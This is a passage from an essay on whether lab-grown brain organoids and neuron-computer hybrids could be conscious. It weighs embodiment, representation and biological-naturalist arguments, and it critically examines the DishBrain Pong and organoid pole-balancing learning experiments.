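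An island of awareness would be more isolated than any of these patients. Bayne and colleagues use the term for a stream of consciousness that receives nothing from the body or the world and cannot affect either. They consider three places where one might exist:

- **A brain outside the body.** Researchers took brains from pigs up to four hours after death and restored circulation and some cell functions. They saw no brain-wide activity, but the solution they used contained a drug that suppresses it.
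- **A disconnected hemisphere.** To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the connections between a damaged hemisphere and the rest of the brain, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply.
- **An organoid.** It has never been connected to a body or to the outside world.

Evidence of consciousness in the pig brain or the hemisphere would seriously challenge the view that consciousness requires ongoing contact with the world, but not the embodiment constraint, because both once belonged to an animal or a person. Of the three, only a conscious organoid could refute that constraint, and whether organoids can be conscious is the question in dispute. Tim Bayne co-wrote both papers. The earlier one left the question open and noted in the organoid's favour that it grows as an intact whole and has not had its structure torn apart.

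Besides a history, isolated tissue may lack the signals from deeper brain structures that keep the cortex active. Bayne and colleagues describe experiments on slabs of cortex that researchers had cut off from the rest of the brain. Slabs about 10 by 6 millimetres were active only now and then, while slabs about 30 by 20 millimetres settled into a slow rhythm like that of dreamless sleep, probably because they no longer received those signals. If the deeper structures only switch the cortex on, electrodes, including those in a hybrid, might be able to do the same job, but stimulating the cortex would not be enough if the activity of those structures is itself part of the physical basis of consciousness.

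An island of awareness would be hard to detect in any case. Scientists trust their measures of consciousness because the scores match what people say and do, but an island produces no speech or behavior to check the scores against. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020) ask whether "consciousness" in such a case still means subjective experience, or only a certain complexity of cortical activity.

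### Representations and their users

The representationalist constraint is that only systems that represent things are candidates for consciousness. Croxford and Bayne point out that many rival theories take this for granted. Higher-order theories are explicitly about representation, and the contents that compete for a global workspace are representations too. In Lamme's theory, feedback binds representations of separate features, such as colour and shape, into a representation of a single object.

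Some philosophers think that a representation gets its content from its relations to the environment, which would leave a disembodied organoid with almost no representational content. Croxford and Bayne are sympathetic to this view, but they rely on the less controversial idea that a pattern of firing is a representation only if something uses it as one. Similarly, seaweed on a beach that happens to spell "dragon" is not the word "dragon" unless something treats it as that word. Croxford and Bayne consider it very unlikely that current disembodied organoids contain anything that uses firing patterns this way, and they doubt that future ones could develop such a user without input from a body or an environment.

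One objection is that organoids might inherit representations from us. The human cortex contains maps of the body, in which activity in a given spot stands for a hand or a foot. If an organoid grew a similar map, perhaps activity in it would stand for a hand too, even though the organoid has none. Croxford and Bayne reply that genes produce only a rough version of these maps, which needs signals from the body to mature. They add that a 3D-printed model of the map would also have the right layout but would represent nothing unless something used it.

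The same point is at issue in a dispute over the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory that structures in the midbrain can support consciousness without a cortex. The philosopher Jonathan Birch and a co-author, Browning, inferred that there would be reason to suspect that an organoid with a working midbrain is conscious. Croxford and Bayne think this misreads Merker, for whom the midbrain matters because it combines information about the body with information about the outside world, and a midbrain in a dish has neither. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024), Birch is sceptical about current organoids for a different reason. They lack a functioning brainstem, as does a brain-dead person, who is not sentient. Birch still sees warning signs that sentient organoids could come in the near future.

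Croxford and Bayne conclude that anyone who accepts the representationalist constraint should worry more about laptops and self-driving cars than about disembodied organoids, because computers clearly use representations. In Undark's *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious* (2025), Owen takes the opposite view because organoids have far more in common with human brains than AI does. They disagree about whether resembling a brain matters more than doing some of what a brain does.

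### How widely the constraints are shared

Croxford and Bayne admit that some theories impose neither constraint. The most important is IIT, under which consciousness depends only on a system's causal structure, not on its past or what it represents. Substance dualists, who think the mind is not physical, have no reason to accept the embodiment constraint. The representationalist constraint also doesn't apply under the mind-brain identity theory, quantum theories of consciousness, or Russellian monism, which holds that the basic constituents of matter have consciousness or a forerunner of it. Biological naturalists who think living neurons are enough could reject both constraints, but those who think consciousness requires a whole organism will accept at least the embodiment constraint.

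Croxford and Bayne reply that the exempt theories attribute consciousness too widely to justify special concern for organoids. IIT allows for consciousness in thermostats, and Russellian monism attributes at least a precursor of it to quarks. Anyone who protected organoids on such grounds would also have to protect thermostats. This argument is a bit hasty, because under IIT, consciousness comes in degrees. IIT's defenders could consistently care about an organoid with a high phi and ignore a thermostat with a tiny one.

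The people who grow organoids are mostly sceptical too. Lavazza and Chinaia (2023), in *Human cerebral organoids*, interviewed 21 of them between December 2020 and February 2022. At least 17 doubted that consciousness could emerge in current organoids, but fewer than 10 said the same about future ones. Their reasons were that organoids are too small and simple, that they don't interact with an environment, and that nobody has a precise definition of consciousness or a validated way to measure it. The second reason is close to the embodiment constraint, and the third is a reason to be agnostic rather than sceptical.

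Lavazza and Chinaia concluded that conscious brain models are a concern "not yet considered pertinent by the scientific community". Wood and colleagues cite this as a striking example of sceptics claiming a consensus, and Lavazza and Chinaia's 21 interviews are weak evidence of one. More than three-quarters of the laboratory heads they contacted were unwilling to take part, and everyone who did had a Western background. Most participants were biologists, and none gave consciousness research as their field. The interviews also ended before Cortical Labs' paper on neurons playing Pong appeared in a journal, so they provide little evidence about hybrids.

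### Tissue with a body or a game

The arguments so far concern tissue connected to nothing. Croxford and Bayne set aside assembloids with sense organs and "cyborg assembloids" joined to robots or computers, which they say "need not flout" either constraint. They add that there may be a strong case for caution about such systems, although whether any of them is conscious is a separate question. So two of the best arguments against conscious organoids don't rule out conscious hybrids, and a hybrid's prospects of being conscious depend on what it takes to satisfy the constraints.

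Croxford and Bayne's embodiment constraint is ambiguous. They first say that a brain needs a history of embodiment *and* of interaction with the world, but when they sum up, they ask for neural states that have adapted to regulating a body *or* to keeping track of an environment. A culture in a CL1 fails the first version because it has no body to regulate; the machine feeds it regardless of how well it plays. It might pass the second, because its firing affects what stimulation comes next, which gives it something to keep track of.

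Even on the second version of the constraint, a few sessions of a game are probably not enough. Croxford and Bayne think interaction matters because it shapes the wiring, and in a fetus it does so while the wiring is forming. Cortical Labs' cultures get their first task only after they have matured, and the navigation task gives them only three possible inputs. The cataract cases suggest that late input can be a poor substitute for early input, at least in a whole brain. The imagined assembloid with a robot body is a better candidate, and it could satisfy either version if its builders connected it early enough.

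Researchers disagree about whether a game is enough of a world for a culture to be embodied in it. *The Technology Opportunities and Challenges of SBI* (2023), a manuscript on synthetic biological intelligence, defines embodiment as having an internal system that interacts with an external environment through a closed loop. Any culture playing Pong meets that definition, but a thermostat roughly meets it too. Thompson and Cosmelli, by contrast, say that a brain in a vat would need real sense organs and limbs, which could be synthetic but not virtual. Part of their reason is that no computer could work out quickly enough everything that a human's senses would deliver. A computer can simulate a six-by-six grid quickly enough, but only because the grid contains so little.

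The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a similar debate about digital copies of brains. Some think a copy would need a detailed simulated body, while others think a working feedback loop with an environment would be enough, as long as the copy could adapt. The second position is easier to defend for a copy of an adult brain than for a culture, because the copy would start with wiring that a real body had already shaped, and a culture would not.

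Using a robot instead of a game doesn't automatically help. In the experiment with the four-legged robot, a simulated obstacle could have triggered the same fixed pattern of light pulses, with no difference to the organoid. What the tissue can gain from its surroundings depends on how much of their structure reaches it. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, if consciousness belongs to an organism and its environment together, as some theories hold, the relevant environment is the organism's own world of meaningful things to sense and do. The food in the navigation game means something to the programmer, but the culture receives only faster or slower pulses.

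*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) is more favorable to virtual worlds, and allows that if consciousness depends on a body and a world, virtual ones could play those roles. But they would then be part of what makes the system conscious, so the candidate for consciousness would be the culture and the game together, and much of that system would be silicon.

The representationalist constraint leads to the same difficulty. In the navigation game, the decoder treats the culture's firing as an instruction, so the firing has a user, but the user is a program. In a footnote, Croxford and Bayne say that their argument strictly requires only that a conscious system be representational. The culture and the decoder together easily meet that requirement, but a laptop also meets it.

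For the tissue to pass without the decoder, some of its neurons would have to use the firing of others as a sign of something, such as the direction of the food, and respond accordingly. It isn't enough that a program can extract the information, as one did in the University of Tokyo experiment, because the organoids themselves may not have used it.

*The Physical Basis of Prediction* (2025) proposes training organoids in simulated tasks and asking which predictive model an organoid uses to achieve its goals. An organoid that used such a model to guide its own activity would contain both a representation and something that uses it. But the question assumes that the organoid has a model and goals, and so far programmers have set the goals.

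An assembloid with sensory and motor parts has a better chance of containing users of its own signals. If cortical tissue responded to signals the retinal part sent through the thalamus, and spinal tissue turned the result into movement, each part would be using signals from another, and the decoder would have very little left to interpret.

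## The case that consciousness needs a living organism, not just living neurons

An assembloid whose parts used one another's signals would still need a machine to keep it alive, as the flat culture in a CL1 does. The CL1's pumps supply nutrients and remove waste, and a heater keeps the culture warm. The neurons burn sugar and repair themselves, as cells in a body do. But the culture has no blood pressure or body temperature to control, and its supply of nutrients doesn't depend on how well it plays the game.

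Biological naturalists disagree about whether consciousness needs a living organism, partly because they have different biological conditions in mind. *Two Flavors of Biological Naturalism* (2026) argues that it is often unclear which property animals have and computers lack, or why that property matters. The main candidates are the material of neurons, the causal powers of brains, computation inseparable from its physical medium, metabolism, and the regulation of a body. A culture of neurons on a chip meets some of these conditions much better than others.

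### Material and causal powers

The easiest requirement for a neuron culture to meet is that a conscious system be made of the right material. Block argues that introspection alone can't settle whether consciousness depends on the brain's computations or on the "meat" that carries them out, as *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) explains. If it depends on the meat, a culture of living neurons has the right material. But *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes meat-based views as being about the biological mechanisms that implement the relevant functions. On that reading, a culture whose neurons performed none of those functions would still not meet the requirement.

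In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle argues that understanding requires more than material. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In a version aimed at brain simulations, the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. The pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but lack the brain's causal powers, meaning its ability to produce mental states.

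Searle doesn't say which features of a brain give it these powers. He allows that Martians might have minds and brains made of something else, and treats this as an empirical question, like whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could support photosynthesis. He also says that a man-made machine with neurons could "obviously" think, provided its nervous system was "sufficiently like ours".

Optimists about hybrids can quote that answer, but their case depends on how much likeness is enough, and the photosynthesis comparison counts against them. Chlorophyll extracted from a leaf still absorbs light, but it can't make sugar without membranes and enzymes in the right arrangement. Cultured neurons fire and change their connections much as neurons in a brain do, but that doesn't show that they have the powers of a brain, which is what Searle was talking about. Until someone identifies the power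 that matters, nobody can say whether a culture has it.

### Computing that stays in its medium

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru propose that consciousness may need the tightly coupled, multi-scale computing found in brains, a view they call biological computationalism. Milinkovic explains in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) that this computing is also hybrid, because discrete events, such as spikes, and continuous changes in voltage and chemistry constantly affect each other. It is metabolically grounded as well, meaning that limited energy affects what a brain can represent and how it learns, not just how fast it works.

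Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, illustrate the last point with neurons that never spike. These neurons combine spikes from many other cells into a smoothly varying voltage, which can carry more information per second than a train of spikes and uses less energy. The need to save energy has helped determine what kind of signal these cells use, whereas a low battery may slow a laptop but doesn't change the program it runs.

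Cultured neurons have the ion channels, branching dendrites and limited energy that Milinkovic and Aru have in mind, so the tissue meets much of their demand. But a flat culture has no separate regions or brain-wide rhythms, so it has fewer scales to couple than a brain does. The hybrid as a whole does worse, because Milinkovic and Aru want "multi-scale coupling without clean interfaces", and an electrode array is a very clean interface. In the navigation game, the software sends in pulses at one of three rates, counts spikes in three patches, and uses no other information about the cells. A larger culture or better software would not fix this.

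### Metabolism

A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, contrasts a cell with a car factory, which does not produce itself.

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that consciousness requires a whole system that produces itself, and that living parts are not enough. Hunger matters to an animal because it will die if it doesn't eat. A robot has no such stake in what happens to it, and they think giving it neurons doesn't change that.

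Bishop and Nasuto cite as evidence a robot that Nasuto and others built, controlled by rat cortical neurons on a multielectrode array. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent back motor commands, but the system showed no sign of agency or understanding. They attribute this to the lack of metabolic, hormonal and bodily context.

That result doesn't support Bishop and Nasuto's diagnosis over others. The culture also lacked the layers and specialised regions of a brain, so most theories of consciousness would have predicted the same result. Bishop and Nasuto also don't say what would have counted as evidence of understanding in such a simple robot.

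Their physiological evidence is better, but it also applies to neurons in a dish. ATP, the molecule that supplies a cell's energy, powers the pumps that keep a neuron able to fire. Outside the cell, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which tends to inhibit firing. A neuron's behaviour therefore depends on its metabolic history as well as its current input. Standard computer hardware has nothing comparable.

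So the case has to rest on how the whole organism is organised. Bishop and Nasuto draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that a living system is closed, meaning that it produces whatever builds or repairs its parts. Rosen's student Aloisius Louie proved that a system either has this closure completely or lacks it. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that nobody can achieve closure by adding parts to a machine.

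If any cell is closed in this sense, each cultured neuron presumably is. The culture and its equipment together are not closed, because a factory made the pumps. But factories also make artificial hearts, and people who have them are conscious. A defender of closure could reply that a heart only moves material, and that closure concerns the chemistry that builds the body. In that case the CL1's pumps don't rule out closure in the culture either.

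The patient's organs still make most of the hormones and other substances that the patient's cells need, whereas a culture gets many of them from a bottle. But that is a difference of degree, and Louie's proof does not allow for degrees of closure.

### Regulating a body

Seth also connects consciousness to life, but he starts with perception. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. A person's experience is the brain's current best guess about what is causing the signals.

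Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body and serve mainly to control it. For example, the brain can treat a predicted blood pressure as a target and act to reach it. Seth thinks this helps explain why emotions feel good or bad, while vision mostly presents objects in space. He suggests that a formless feeling of simply being alive may underlie all other experience.

Seth extends the argument to single cells. A neuron has to maintain itself too, and some of its spikes may prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. He uses the free energy principle to argue that a cell maintaining its chemistry and a brain predicting its sensory input are both keeping themselves in statistically expected states. He concludes that a conscious AI would have to be alive, though he admits that his case may be entirely wrong.

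A culture has the bottom level that this account describes, but not the top. Its neurons maintain themselves, and if Seth is right about spikes, some of their firing helps keep them alive. But a culture has no body to sense or control, so it lacks the process that is supposed to make experiences feel good or bad.

Seth thinks having a body is probably very important for consciousness and perhaps necessary, but he also finds it conceivable that consciousness is biological and needs no body. He therefore doesn't claim that only a whole organism could be conscious, and he calls organoids an "interesting test case" rather than ruling them out.

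The link between the levels is also disputed. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees that consciousness depends on biology but doubts that living things generally act to avoid surprise. A male funnel-web spider can spend many years ambushing prey from his den, where life is predictable, but he must leave and face uncertainty to mate because no female will come to him. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and get no feedback on whether the timing was good.

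If Godfrey-Smith is right, a neuron's chemical upkeep and a brain's perception may have much less in common than Seth thinks. That would weaken the best reason for treating self-maintaining neurons as a step toward consciousness.

It also weakens the possible claim that Cortical Labs' cultures already regulate themselves. The company's random-pulse feedback is based on the free energy principle, so learning to avoid random pulses could look like self-regulation. But the pulses don't affect whether a culture gets nutrients, so it could become very good at avoiding surprise without affecting its chances of survival.

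Kleiner's more general worry, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, is that engineers could build most of the properties Seth discusses into machines, and have already started on some. Biological naturalists must then either pick a property and risk having to call some future machine conscious, or keep switching to properties that machines still lack.

Kleiner proposes defining biological naturalism as the view that no formal description captures what makes something conscious. Engineers need a formal description to build a machine, so on this view they could not make a machine conscious by design. This restriction doesn't apply to cultured tissue, because researchers don't build it from a complete description. They supply cells and chemicals, and the tissue grows.

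### Making survival depend on the tissue

Engineers could give a culture some control over its own survival. In the navigation game, for example, the culture's glucose level could fall over time, and reaching the food could release a dose of real glucose. This differs from adding a hunger score to the software. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes that a simulated internal state may do a similar job to a biological one but is not physically the same process. A real shortage would also affect the neurons directly, without an encoder.

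The threat of death would not be enough to produce regulation. Neurons that starve to death can't learn from it, and mature neurons don't divide, so the survivors can't pass on whatever saved them. The shortage would have to be mild enough for the cells to recover, and it would have to change their firing in a way that made useful moves more likely.

Researchers could check for this by changing which move brings glucose and seeing whether the culture adjusts. They would also need a second group of cultures that received the same amounts of glucose at the same times as the first group, regardless of their own moves. If both groups improved equally, the glucose would be helping the neurons work better, and the cultures would not be regulating anything.

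A culture that passed this test would be controlling a condition it needed to survive, which is a modest version of what Seth describes. Seth thinks robots that had to manage their energy and protect their structure could have real homeostasis, keeping their internal conditions stable, but not autopoiesis. The hybrid would have both, with homeostasis through the loop and autopoiesis in its cells.

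One glucose level is still very little to regulate. Seth thinks conscious experience combines many signals from the body and the world to guide action, and he suggests that some living things may be unconscious because they don't need to do this.

Bishop and Nasuto would object for another reason. They call a system weakly embodied if engineers make its parts and join them together, and strongly embodied if the system's own activity produces and sustains all its parts. The glucose experiment is weakly embodied because the tissue neither makes nor repairs its pump. Replacing the pump with living blood vessels and a beating heart organoid would bring the system closer to strong embodiment, but it would then need a gut, a liver and other organs. If engineers replaced every engineered part this way, they would have grown an animal, which would no longer be a hybrid in any interesting sense.

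### Patients on life support

One reply from people who think these requirements are too strict is that the cells in a culture already maintain themselves, so the culture is alive in the sense that matters. But liver cells in a dish maintain themselves too, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious, so anyone who gives this reply has to say what neurons add. If neurons matter because they signal to one another in the right way, then the argument depends on how the tissue is organised, and being alive is at most one of several requirements.

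The other reply is that machines also keep many conscious people alive. A ventilator can breathe for a patient, a dialysis machine can clean the blood, and a mechanical pump can do the work of the heart while the patient is awake. If people can stay conscious while machines do these jobs, it is hard to see why a culture's reliance on machines should count against its being conscious.

The comparison does show that a conscious system need not keep itself alive by its own actions. It is weaker evidence on whether consciousness requires bodily regulation, because life support replaces only part of that regulation. A patient on a ventilator still produces hormones and adjusts the width of blood vessels. The brain also still monitors signals from the body, so the patient can feel short of breath if the machine delivers too little air. If a CL1's pump failed, the neurons would deteriorate, but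 the culture has no circuit for detecting the problem and no way to correct it.

Nasuto (2014) draws a distinction that fits this contrast. In some combinations of nerves and machines, such as prostheses and brain implants, a sentient being is in charge. In others, including robots run by cultured neurons, Nasuto thinks a formal system is in charge. Life support belongs with the prostheses because it serves someone who was already conscious. This classification assumes that the culture is not sentient, so it can't be used as evidence that it isn't.

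A patient's brain also developed in a body, so it satisfies the embodiment constraint that Croxford and Bayne defend and is not evidence about tissue that never had a body. A very premature baby is a closer comparison, because it has never kept itself alive without help. The placenta sustained it before birth, and an incubator, a ventilator and a feeding tube may do so afterwards. If such a baby becomes conscious before it can live without this support, as many people believe, then a lifelong dependence on outside support does not rule out consciousness, which removes one objection to consciousness in cultures. But the baby has a heart and lungs, and a brainstem that receives signals from them and helps control them, so it is not an example of consciousness in tissue that never had a body.

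## What cultured neurons have learned, and how much of the work software does

A premature baby's brain is already changing in response to its body and surroundings. If neurons in a dish can do the same, the case against conscious cultures becomes weaker. Croxford and Bayne ask for neural states that have adapted to an environment. Similarly, a culture that had to act to get its glucose would be regulating something only if it adjusted whenever different actions were needed. Several groups report that cultured neurons have learned to hit a ball, balance a pole or find food. But every hybrid contains software, and in some of these experiments the software may have done most or all of the learning.

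Control is easier than learning. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes early cultures that steered simulated animals, robots and an aircraft. If a program turns a robot's wheel whenever certain neurons fire, those neurons control the wheel from the start. According to *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, some simulated animals avoided obstacles or followed objects without any learning. Tissue has learned a task only if its performance improves because of the consequences of its earlier actions, and the improvement comes from a change in the tissue.

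The decoder is therefore the first thing to check. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* describes some decoders that follow a simple rule, such as turning a wheel faster when there are more spikes, and others that use machine learning to interpret the tissue's signals. A decoder that keeps training can get better at a task even if the tissue doesn't change, which a fixed rule can't do.

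### Neurons that play Pong

The best-known evidence that cultured neurons learn comes from DishBrain, Cortical Labs' earlier system, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew flat cultures from the cortex of mouse embryos and from human stem cells. They put roughly 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells on each chip and connected it to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong, with one paddle and one ball.

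Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area signaled the ball's position. Which electrode was active indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle (place coding). The pulse rate indicated how close the ball was, rising from 4 pulses per second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted spikes in two sets of "motor" patches elsewhere on the chip. More activity in one set moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.

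When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received pulses from random electrodes at random times for four seconds, at 5 pulses per second and twice the usual voltage. After a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

The decoder used no machine learning. In a pilot study, an algorithm chose among six layouts of the motor patches, but the team then fixed one layout for every culture. The software did rescale the activity of each set of patches toward 20 spikes per second. Without that correction, a culture that was naturally more active on one side would have driven the paddle into a corner. The correction did not use the ball's position, so it could not have learned to play.

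Each session lasted 20 minutes. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes with the rest, using the average number of hits before a miss:

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Hits per rally, first 5 minutes | Hits per rally, minutes 6 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Neurons that received no stimulation | 42 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
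| A chip with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Random noise generated by software | 38 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Only the two groups of neurons playing the game improved significantly. The team also reported Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual sessions. In the last 15 minutes, human cultures beat the cell-free chips by 0.83, the unstimulated neurons by 1.14 and the software noise by 1.68. Mouse cultures beat the same three controls by 0.55, 0.82 and 1.30. Human cultures beat mouse cultures by only 0.36.

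These effect sizes are respectable, but the level of play was very low. In the last 15 minutes, human cultures still missed the opening ball in 48% of rallies, compared with 53% for a chip containing only fluid. They had also started significantly worse than the fluid-only chip, so about half of their improvement only brought them up to its level. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the neurons initially controlled the paddle badly or were perhaps exploring. The sudden stimulation may also have disturbed the cultures, which then settled down, although that would not explain why they ended up ahead.

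The cultures mostly lost any gains between sessions. Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one session to the next over several days, and the cultures seemed to start over each time.

### Why random pulses might teach anything

A culture has no obvious reason to care about hitting a ball. Kagan and colleagues chose their feedback to test the free energy principle, which starts from the idea of surprise. If a system gives some sensory input *s* the probability *p*(*s*), its surprise at receiving that input is −ln *p*(*s*). Surprise is hard to calculate directly, so the theory proposes that living systems reduce a related quantity, free energy:

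*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

Here *D* measures how far the system's current guess about the causes of its input is from the best possible guess. *D* is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low. A system can do this by improving its guesses or by acting to bring about the input it expects. The second option is called active inference.

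The theory predicts that cultures playing Pong will drift toward activity that produces hits, even without a reward, because a miss brings four seconds of unpredictable input.

To check this, the team used the unpredictability of the neurons' own firing as a rough stand-in for surprise. For a group of electrodes with probability *p* of a spike in a given tenth of a second, they calculated the entropy:

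*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses, as the theory predicts. But it also rose in a version of the experiment where a miss led to silence. After adjustment for the number of spikes, it rose higher there than after random pulses. Kagan and colleagues call their results supportive but not conclusive.

They also mention a more ordinary explanation, that the regular pulses after a hit might strengthen the connections that had just been active, while the random pulses after a miss might disrupt them. This would improve play without the culture predicting anything, so learning alone would not show that the neurons represent the ball.

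### Was it the feedback?

A second experiment compared three kinds of feedback over 486 sessions, using mouse and human neurons. Some cultures received the usual pulses after hits and misses. In the "silent" condition, a hit brought no special pulses, and a miss only paused all stimulation before the ball restarted. In the "no-feedback" condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued, with the cultures still receiving pulses that indicated where the ball was.

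Cultures given the usual feedback had rallies 43% longer in the last 15 minutes than their own rallies at rest. The increase was 21% in the silent condition and 8% with no feedback. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly during the session. The effect size (Hedges' *g*) was 0.85 for the usual feedback compared with none, and 0.40 compared with silence.

The results suggest that information about the ball is not enough and that something has to happen after a miss. But the three conditions differed in more than whether the consequences depended on the culture's play. The usual feedback delivered many extra pulses, at a higher voltage, and the no-feedback game had no restarts, so the ball followed different paths.

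The controls without neurons also show that playing and resting are hard to compare. Chips covered with human kidney cells, which don't fire, had rallies 19% longer during play than at rest. Chips with only fluid had rallies 14% longer, compared with 45% for chips with neurons. Neither control improved significantly over the session, so they did not appear to learn, but something other than neurons was lengthening the rallies. One possible cause is the electrodes picking up the stimulation itself and the software counting it as spikes. The team had seen this problem in pilot tests and changed the software to ignore the recordings whenever it sent a pulse.

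Together, the two experiments make it likely that the neurons' activity changed during play in a way that improved their score, but they don't establish that this happened because the pulses depended on how the neurons played. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics of the stimulation differed between conditions and recommend testing stimulation decoupled from the game.

### The dispute over "sentience"

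The word "sentience" in the DishBrain paper's title caused more controversy than the data. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition they took from work on the free energy principle. But most readers understand the word to mean the capacity to feel.

In March 2023, thirty neuroscientists and philosophers replied in the same journal with *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the original paper had attracted favourable media coverage but a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". Their objections included unsupported terminology, overselling, missing citations of earlier work and the risk that misunderstandings would distort ethical debate.

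Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant to give the word "sentience" a more modest meaning. Under the free energy principle, "surprise" and "belief" also have technical meanings that involve no feelings. They pointed out that researchers have used at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and that the published version of their paper defined sentience clearly. They accepted that their introduction had left out relevant work and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

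They also cited an analysis in which fewer than 9% of responses to their work were negative. Those responses included fears about creating "zombies", so the analysis probably covered the general public as well as specialists. Many neuroscientists could therefore have objected to the work even if most of the public liked it.

Kagan and colleagues are entitled to define a technical term, but people who read only the paper's title won't see the definition. Under that definition, the claim is also irrelevant to whether DishBrain was conscious. A heating system that learned a household's habits from its sensors would be responsive and adaptive, but few people would conclude that it felt warmth. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre when the paper appeared described the cultures' behaviour as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses", which is compatible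 with everything the team measured.

### A race against algorithms

Several of the DishBrain researchers later compared the cultures with DQN, A2C and PPO, three standard algorithms that learn games by trial and error. When each algorithm got only about as much play as a culture gets in a session, the cultures improved faster, which the researchers interpreted as evidence that neurons need fewer samples to learn.

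Comparing cultures and algorithms after the same amount of play leaves out two advantages of the algorithms. A computer can run thousands of games of Pong in the time a culture takes to play a few dozen rallies, and with enough practice the algorithms become very good, while the cultures averaged about one hit per rally. The algorithms also keep what they have learned between sessions, whereas a culture like those in DishBrain would have to start again each time.

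Equal numbers of rallies don't mean equal amounts of training either. After a miss, an algorithm gets a single low score, but a culture gets four seconds of strong stimulation that physically affects its cells. So the comparison supports only the claim that neurons can make small improvements quickly, in a setting where the algorithms have barely started to learn.

### An organoid with a coach

Organoids have produced a larger improvement on a harder task. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (*Cell Reports*, 2026), Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues used mouse organoids to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart, a standard test in engineering. The pole always starts to fall, so the controller has to keep correcting it.

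The team first recorded each organoid's spontaneous activity to locate neurons, then stimulated those neurons one at a time to see which others responded. It used the results to pick two input neurons and two output neurons with strong connections between them. When the pole was upright, both inputs received about 1.1 pulses per second. The rates diverged as the pole tilted, and at the failure angle of 16 degrees, one input received about 0.8 and the other 8.9. The software used a fixed rule to convert the difference between the two output neurons' firing rates into the direction and force of its push on the cart.

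A further group of neurons was there only for training. The software stimulated them after a fall, and only if the organoid's average over its last five attempts was below its average over the last twenty. In the "adaptive" condition, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose which two sites to stimulate. It gave each candidate *i* a value *V* and updated it after every attempt:

*V*ᵢ ← *V*ᵢ + 0.3 × (*R* − *V*ᵢ) × *E*ᵢ

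*R* is how long the pole stayed up, and *E*ᵢ rises when the algorithm stimulates candidate *i*, then fades. Candidates stimulated before long balancing times gained value, so the algorithm became more likely to choose them again.

The organoids trained in cycles of about 15 minutes, with 45 minutes of rest between them. The team called a cycle proficient if the organoid's best attempts lasted longer than about 20 seconds. They based this benchmark on the top 1% of results from a program that pushed the cart at random. The percentages below come from the preprint.

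| Training after a fall | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Five random sites | 68 | 4.4% |
| Two sites chosen by the algorithm, alternating with the other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Two sites chosen by the algorithm in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports 46% for adaptive training and 4.5% for random training. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* gives nearly the same figures and specifies that the 46% comes from continuous adaptive training. The random cycles, however, come from experiments in which the team switched between conditions. A fairer comparison uses only those experiments, where the figures are 22.8% for adaptive training and 4.4% for random training. That is still a fivefold difference, though the 4.4%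 represents only three of 68 cycles.

Even that comparison changes both how the sites were chosen and how many were stimulated, since random training used five sites and adaptive training two. Stimulating any two sites may disturb a network less than stimulating five. A condition with two random sites would have separated the explanations. The cycles are also not independent. The public data set, Robbins's *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (2025), contains 432 cycles from only 19 organoids, and performance tended to stay high or low for hours at a time.

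The researchers also replaced input and output neurons that never kept the pole up for 10 seconds in the first cycle. This is reasonable engineering and can't easily explain the differences between conditions, but it means the results come from circuits they had selected for early promise.

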